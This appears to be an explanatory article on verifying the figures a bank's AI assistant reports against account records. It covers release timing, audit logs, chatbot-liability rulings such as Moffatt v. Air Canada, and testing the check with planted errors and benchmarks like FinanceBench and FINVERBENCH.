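If the software releases an answer sentence by sentence and the third sentence fails, the customer has already read the first two, and the software can no longer rewrite them to fit. Answers about balances and payments are usually short, so the bank should check the whole answer before releasing any of it, and keep sentence-by-sentence release for long reports.

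How long a check takes depends mostly on whether it uses a language model. Solatorio's verifier takes time proportional to the number of figures. Solatorio calls the added delay negligible but does not measure it. FinGround takes 6.1 seconds per claim with GPT-4o, so checking four figures one after another would take about 24 seconds. Checking them in parallel would take about six seconds, which is still a long wait.

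When figures are checked in parallel, the slowest check determines the delay. If each of four checks has a 95% chance of finishing within 0.34 seconds, as with FinGround's smaller model, and their times are independent, the chance that all four finish within 0.34 seconds is only 0.95⁴, or about 81%.

The software needs a time limit that covers the lookup, the comparison and any retry. Three seconds might suit a customer asking for a balance, while an analyst who has requested a long report can wait longer. When the time runs out, the software treats any figure it hasn't finished checking as unverified, just as it would if the database were unavailable. Otherwise, a check meant to fail closed would release unverified figures when the database slows down at the busiest times of day.

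### Moffatt v. Air Canada and later rulings

Companies also have a legal reason to check what their chatbots tell customers. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares after their grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot answered that passengers could apply within 90 days of the date on the ticket, even if they had already travelled. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction, but did not receive it.

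Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, so they had to show that the airline owed them a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on an ordinary page or in a chatbot's answer. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the right policy through the link, because customers should not have to check one part of a company's website against another. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

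A small-claims decision carries little weight as a precedent, but the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany reached a similar result in May 2026. It rejected a cosmetic medicine practice's defence that its chatbot was a third party. The chatbot had described the practice's two directors as medical specialists, although neither had completed specialist training. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares the two cases.

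The practice said that the chatbot drew only on the practice's own website and FAQs, which contained no such claim, but this retrieval grounding was no defence. After the complaint, the practice added an instruction to the prompt and a filter that blocked the word "specialist" from the chatbot's answers. The court treated this as evidence that the practice controlled the chatbot and could reasonably have prevented the false answers before launch. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling was not final in June 2026, and the practice could appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

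Later that month, a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), issued an interim injunction against Google, whose AI summary above its search results had wrongly linked two publishing companies to subscription scams. The court treated the summary as Google's own statement, partly because it made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Vetrugno (2026) observes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that this theory of liability was unusual, though the falsehood was ordinary.

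LG München I found that Google could check a summary, at least by comparing it with its source pages. It also held that a company remains liable for a false statement even if users could have disproved it with further research. ASIS International reports that Google announced an appeal.

Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) contrasts the Munich judgment with one issued a few days later by the Regional Court of Berlin II, which rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search. The Decoder explains that the search engine had listed perfume brands and linked to shops that sold cheaper imitations, and that the court saw this as presenting information already available on other sites. The Berlin ruling would do little to help a bank whose assistant misstates a balance, since the bank itself holds the correct one.

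None of these cases concerned a figure from a database, and the law differs between countries. Under the Canadian standard of reasonable care, a bank that checked every figure could offer the tribunal some evidence of that care. The Munich injunction did not depend on fault, so under that approach a check would protect the bank only if it prevented the false statement.

Solatorio notes that data providers may also hesitate to take part if they fear liability for the answer, because a badge ties a number to a particular provider.

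### What the log should contain

Air Canada also weakened its case by relying on contract terms it did not submit and by offering no figure for the reduced fare. The tribunal therefore accepted Moffatt's account of a phone call in which an employee said the fare would be about $380 each way. A bank could have the same problem if it can't show what its assistant told a customer and why.

The software should record enough for someone to repeat the check later and get the same result. For the miscopied balance, the log entry might look like this:

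| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Draft text | "Your available balance is $1,294.17." |
| Record identifier | Core account system, current-01, available balance |
| Reference value | 1249.17 US dollars |
| Time read | 1 March 2026, 09:14:07, with time zone |
| Rule applied | Balances, version 3: match to the cent |
| Result and action | Mismatch; replaced the figure; second check passed |
| Released text | "Your available balance is $1,249.17." |

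The log should include the record's value as well as its identifier, because the balance will have changed by the time anyone investigates. It should also include the rule's version number, because an old decision may look wrong under a newer rule, for example if the bank later allows rounded balances. Logging the value in the model's prompt helps to trace the cause of a failure. For a derived figure, the log should also include the query and its result.

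The software should save the entry before it releases the answer. It should also keep entries for rejected drafts, because without them an answer that passed on the fifth attempt would look the same as one that passed on the first. *Verified, not generated* recommends a similar record of what was checked, by whom and when, to keep a label accurate as the volume of material grows.

Somebody could still alter a record later. Solatorio describes an optional extension in which the data provider digitally signs each record so that software can detect any change. The log also contains another copy of customers' balances and questions, so the bank has to protect it as carefully as the accounts and delete entries it no longer needs.

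## Testing the check before and after launch

The bank should measure how many errors the check misses and how many correct figures it rejects before letting it withhold answers. The bank needs five measures because each stage of the check can fail separately.

| Measure | Definition | If the result is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Figures found | Share of the figures in the answers that the extractor finds | Customers see figures that nothing has checked. |
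| Figures matched | Share of the found figures for which the software fetches the right record | The check withholds correct figures or compares them with the wrong value. |
| Missed errors | Share of wrong figures that pass | Customers act on wrong figures. |
| False alarms | Share of correct figures that the check rejects | Customers wait for retries or get no figure. |
| Answers withheld | Share of answers that customers don't receive in full | Customers have to look elsewhere or call the bank. |

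The count of missed errors must include wrong figures that the extractor never found. If the extractor finds 95% of the wrong figures and the comparison rejects 95% of those, the check catches only about 90% of the wrong figures (0.95 × 0.95).

A single accuracy score doesn't distinguish wrong answers from declined questions. *FinanceBench* (Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, 2023) asked models 150 questions about company filings. With the same search tool, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 each got 29 right. But GPT-4-Turbo gave 20 wrong answers and declined to answer 101 questions, while Llama 2 gave 104 wrong answers and declined 17. Both models are now obsolete, but a bank would still much prefer a model that declines more often and gives fewer wrong answers.

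Accuracy is just as uninformative for a system that looks for errors. In FINVERBENCH, Panda's test of whether models can tell if company accounts are consistent, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick were both 59.0% accurate. GPT-5.5 reported an error in all 105 sets of accounts, including the 43 that had none. Llama 4 Maverick found 66.1% of the errors and wrongly reported errors in 51.2% of the clean accounts.

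### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the assistant writes 10,000 figures, 1% of which are wrong, and the check catches 90% of the errors but also rejects 2% of the correct figures.

| | Rejected | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Correct figures | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 288 alarms, or 31%, flag figures that are wrong. The check classifies 97.9% of the figures correctly, which is worse than the 99% a program would score by passing everything. It is still useful because it reduces the share of wrong figures among those customers see from 1% to about 0.1%.

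Reducing false alarms would increase the share of alarms that are real far more than catching the last few errors would. If the check caught all 100 errors, 34% of its alarms would be real. If it still caught 90 but rejected only 0.2% of correct figures, 82% of its alarms would be real.

The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of figures in an answer. If false alarms are independent and affect 2% of correct figures, an answer with five correct figures has a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.98⁵) of at least one. In practice, false alarms often occur together, for example when the extractor misreads the date of a whole table. The check then stops fewer answers than this calculation predicts, but each stopped answer contains several false alarms. The bank should therefore count withheld answers directly instead of calculating them from the rate per figure.

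Published tests usually contain many more errors than real traffic does. A third of ClaimDB's claims were false, for example. The bank can use such a test to estimate the share of errors the check misses and the share of correct figures it flags, but it has to recalculate the share of alarms that are real for its own error rate.

### A test with planted errors

The bank can test the check in five steps:

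1. Collect real answers, with the records as they stood when the assistant wrote each one.
2. Have staff label every figure by hand, noting what it measures, its reference value and whether it is correct.
3. Plant errors of all six kinds, from invented figures to outdated ones, in copies of the correct answers.
4. Run the check silently on live traffic, so that it records its verdicts without changing what customers see.
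5. After launch, have staff label a sample of the answers that passed.

Real answers contain wording that a programmer would not think to test, such as "twelve hundred dollars". The people who label these answers should not see the check's results, which could influence their labels.

A program can plant most of the errors by editing the answer, for example by swapping two digits or replacing the available balance with the ledger balance. The bank plants an outdated figure by changing the test record and leaving the answer alone. It plants an invented figure by adding an overdraft limit to an answer about an account that has none, and the correct verdict is then "unverifiable". The test also needs plenty of unchanged answers to reveal false alarms.

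Suppose the check rejects all 300 planted errors. If its true miss rate is *p* and the errors are independent, the chance of a perfect result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is 4.9% for a miss rate of 1%. A perfect result therefore rules out a miss rate much above 1% with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 0.9%. When there are no misses, dividing 3 by the number of planted errors gives this upper limit approximately. One miss in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and three misses raise it to about 2.6%.

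The limit applies only to the mixture of errors in the test. If the 300 errors include 50 of each kind, the check could catch them all and still have a miss rate of up to 5.8% for any one kind. To get the 1% limit for every kind, the bank needs 300 of each, or 1,800 in total. The errors should also vary in wording and field, since 300 digit swaps in the same sentence amount to little more than one test.

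The same reasoning applies to false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4 raised none on FINVERBENCH's 43 clean accounts, but Panda calculates that its true rate could still be as high as 8.2%. The shortcut gives 7% because it is slightly less cautious than Panda's interval. At a rate of 8.2%, a bank's check would stop about 35% of answers that contain five correct figures.

### Problems with FINVERBENCH's planted errors

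Planted errors can be easier to find than real ones. Panda made FINVERBENCH from the accounts of 43 large American companies, changing one figure in each faulty copy, usually by 0.5% to 20%. One change turned $532 million into $534.66 million in accounts that otherwise used whole millions. Claude Sonnet 4 found all 62 errors in the main test, sometimes by pointing to the odd decimals. Once Panda had rounded the altered figures, it found only 79%. The bank should likewise format planted figures like real ones.

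Of the 1,942 planted errors in the full collection, 119 were impossible to find because they changed a value that did not appear in the text the models received. Panda relabelled these as lacking enough information and left them out of the scores. A bank would plant the same kind of undetectable error if it changed a customer's ledger balance in the test database and expected an alarm on an answer that mentions only the available balance.

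The prompt's checklist probably contributed to the very high false alarm rates in this test. It included an instruction to check whether cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory added up to total current assets. For Cisco, those three came to $18.2 billion and the total was $35.0 billion, because the simplified accounts left out other current assets. GPT-4.1 reported the difference as an error. In 39 of its 41 false alarms, the arithmetic was right but the accounts omitted some of the items.

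Panda also tested an ordinary program that checked 15 relationships between figures. It raised no false alarms, but caught only 52.8% of the errors in the full collection. It caught even tiny errors in the relationships it covered, but missed large ones elsewhere. Adding rules that ignored missing items raised both its catch rate and its false alarm rate to 100%. A bank's check may likewise miss an error because nobody has written a rule for that field, in which case a tighter tolerance would not help.

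Results from one model don't carry over to its successor. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged none of the clean accounts, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged all 43. If the bank's check uses a language model to read answers, the bank should repeat the whole test whenever it changes that model.

### Checking the answer key with FinanceBench

A test's reliability depends on how accurately its answers are labelled. Islam and colleagues ran 16 combinations of model and setup on their 150 questions and labelled all 2,400 answers by hand as correct, incorrect or a failure to answer. They accepted very small rounding errors and answers in billions instead of millions. They marked an answer incorrect if it reached the right figure by reasoning that contradicted the evidence. One researcher labelled each answer, and the team discussed the difficult ones.

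Tesseract Academy's *Provenance beats plausibility, but only if you scope it* (July 2026) uses these labels to test a simple check that requires no language model. The check rejects an answer if its figure does not appear on the page that FinanceBench cites as evidence. Of the 1,617 answers that attempted a figure, people had marked 31.2% incorrect. The check caught 57.4% of those incorrect answers. It rejected 39.5% of all 1,617 answers, and 45.5% of the rejected answers were incorrect. Accuracy was 78.0% among the answers it passed, compared with 68.8% before the check.

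By those percentages, the check rejected about 290 of 505 wrong answers and 348 of 1,112 correct ones. If only 1% of the answers had been wrong, fewer than 2% of those it rejected would have been wrong. Searching the whole filing instead of the cited page reduced the share of errors caught to 3.6%, because a typical filing contained 1,270 different numbers and the cited page only 69.

Many of the false alarms involved derived figures. Tesseract Academy found that the correct answers to 32 of 51 questions with numeric answers did not appear in the cited evidence. For example, one question asks for the games company Activision Blizzard's revenue divided by the average value of its property and equipment. The evidence in the original data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, gives revenue of $6,489 million and property values of $253 million and $282 million. The average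 is $267.5 million, so the answer is 24.26, which appears nowhere in the evidence.

Tesseract Academy tried accepting any figure that simple arithmetic could produce from the cited numbers. The check then accepted 629 of the 638 answers it had previously rejected, many of them wrong. With 69 numbers on a page, there are 4,692 ways to divide one by another, so some calculation will produce almost any figure. The check has to use the calculation that the question requires. A narrower rule, which rejected an answer only if the arithmetic it showed was incorrect, worked better. People had marked 91% of the answers it rejected as incorrect, though it rejected only 1.4% of all answers.

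The reanalysis also found unit errors in the answer key. FinanceBench stores each correct answer in two places, and for 15 of the 51 questions the two differ by a factor of exactly 100. One of these questions asks for Activision Blizzard's average capital spending as a percentage of revenue over three years. The dataset gives 1.9%, but the files of model results give 0.019, according to Tesseract Academy. The 1.9% figure matches the company's accounts, which give yearly figures of 2.2%, 1.7% and 1.8%. The other figure, 0.019, is the same value written as a ratio, but a program that ignored the missing percent sign would mark correct answers wrong.

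The dataset has other problems that matter when testing a strict check:

- The answer key on Hugging Face gives 3M's property and equipment as $8.70 billion. The balance sheet lists $8,738 million, which rounds to $8.74 billion.
- For Adobe's operating margin, the key correctly gives 34.6%, but its written justification divides profit by subscription revenue alone. That calculation gives 37.2%.
- Nine of the 150 questions have broken or missing source documents, according to *Enhancing Q&A with Domain-Specific Fine-Tuning and Iterative Reasoning* (2024).

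FinanceBench's page numbers are one lower than the PDF's because they start at zero. Tesseract Academy also lists this as a defect, but it is a choice documented in the instructions for Patronus AI's *FinanceBench* repository.

Even infrequent labelling mistakes can outnumber real errors when real errors are rare. In the bank's example, 9,702 correct figures and 10 wrong ones pass the check. If staff mistakenly label 1% of those correct figures as wrong, they will report about 97 missed errors that don't exist. A second person should therefore review every case where the label differs from the check's result.

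### Why scores from open-domain fact-checking don't transfer

*QuanTemp* (Venktesh V, Anand and colleagues, 2024) also tests systems on numeric claims, using 15,514 claims about politics and the news from 45 fact-checking organisations and 423,320 web passages as evidence. Systems label each claim true, false or conflicting. The best one scored 58.3 out of 100 on macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the three labels so that rare labels count as much as common ones. A program that labelled every claim false would be right 58% of the time but would score about 24.

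CheckThat! 2025, a research competition, used these claims and added Spanish and Arabic ones. The winning team's paper, *LIS at CheckThat! 2025* (Le, Badache and colleagues, 2025), reports scores of 59.5 in English, 50.3 in Spanish and 96.2 in Arabic. The Arabic data had no "conflicting" label, which was the hardest one in English. This explains only part of the high Arabic score, because the second-best Arabic system scored 63.5.

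Abdallah, Fekry and El-Beltagy (2025) presented that system in *NGU_Research at CheckThat2025*. When they tested it on a sample of about 100 English claims, its search put a relevant passage among the top 15 results only 69% of the time. They also note that the labels depend on editorial practice. A "half-true" claim counts as conflicting in English and Spanish, while in Arabic any doubt makes a claim false.

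A bank's check avoids most of these difficulties. The login and the field name identify the record, so the software does not have to search the web for evidence. Fact-checkers also choose disputed claims, so most of the claims they check are false, whereas a bank's assistant should be right nearly all the time.

The claims in QuanTemp also differ from the figures a bank would check. One claim is that American families making $86,000 would see an average tax increase of $794 under a Republican plan. The $794 appears in the evidence, but the claim is false because only a small share of households would pay more. Comparing a balance with its database field requires no such judgement. We therefore can't infer how well a bank's check would perform from the score of 59 on QuanTemp or the 96 in Arabic.

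*A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (Venktesh V, Prabhu and Anand, 2025) presents a later version that identifies the relevant evidence for each claim, so researchers can score the search separately from the verdict. A bank should likewise measure record matching separately from the comparison.

*ClaimIQ at CheckThat! 2025* (Anik, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition model that scored 94.5 on the claims used during development and 42.4 on the final test. The paper suggests that the model had learned patterns peculiar to the development data, or that the evidence and wording in the final test were different. The same could happen to a bank's check, so the bank should reserve some labelled answers for a final test only and keep them from the people who adjust the check.

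### Silent running and sampling

During the silent run, staff can review every alarm, which at the rates in the example means 288 figures out of 10,000. They will see which rules cause the false alarms and can fix them before any customer loses an answer. Customers still receive unchecked answers during the run, so the bank should correct any serious error it finds. If the assistant has not launched yet, employees can try it on their own accounts. A hospital should not run a dose check silently unless a pharmacist reviews every dose before a patient receives it.

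Missed errors are harder to find because they are among the figures that passed. In the example, 10 of the 9,712 figures that passed are wrong. A random sample of 300 would have only a 27% chance of including at least one of these errors, and staff would have to label about 2,500 figures to have a 95% chance.

Sampling more heavily where errors are likely makes missed errors easier to find. Suppose 1,000 of the passed figures are derived and contain eight of the ten errors. A sample of 300 derived figures would have a 94% chance of including at least one. The bank should also take a smaller sample of the other figures, in case it is wrong about where the errors are. To estimate the overall miss rate, it has to weight each group by its true size, because the extra derived figures would otherwise make the check look worse than it is.

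The bank should keep taking samples after launch, since new products and new wording can introduce errors that the original test did not cover. It can also send a few planted errors through the check every hour, using a test account. If one passes, something has probably broken.

The alarm rate is another useful signal. If it jumps from 3% to 20% overnight, the cause is more likely to be a renamed database field or a failed export than a decline in the model. A drop to zero is more worrying, because it may mean that the extractor has stopped finding figures and the assistant's answers are reaching customers unchecked.
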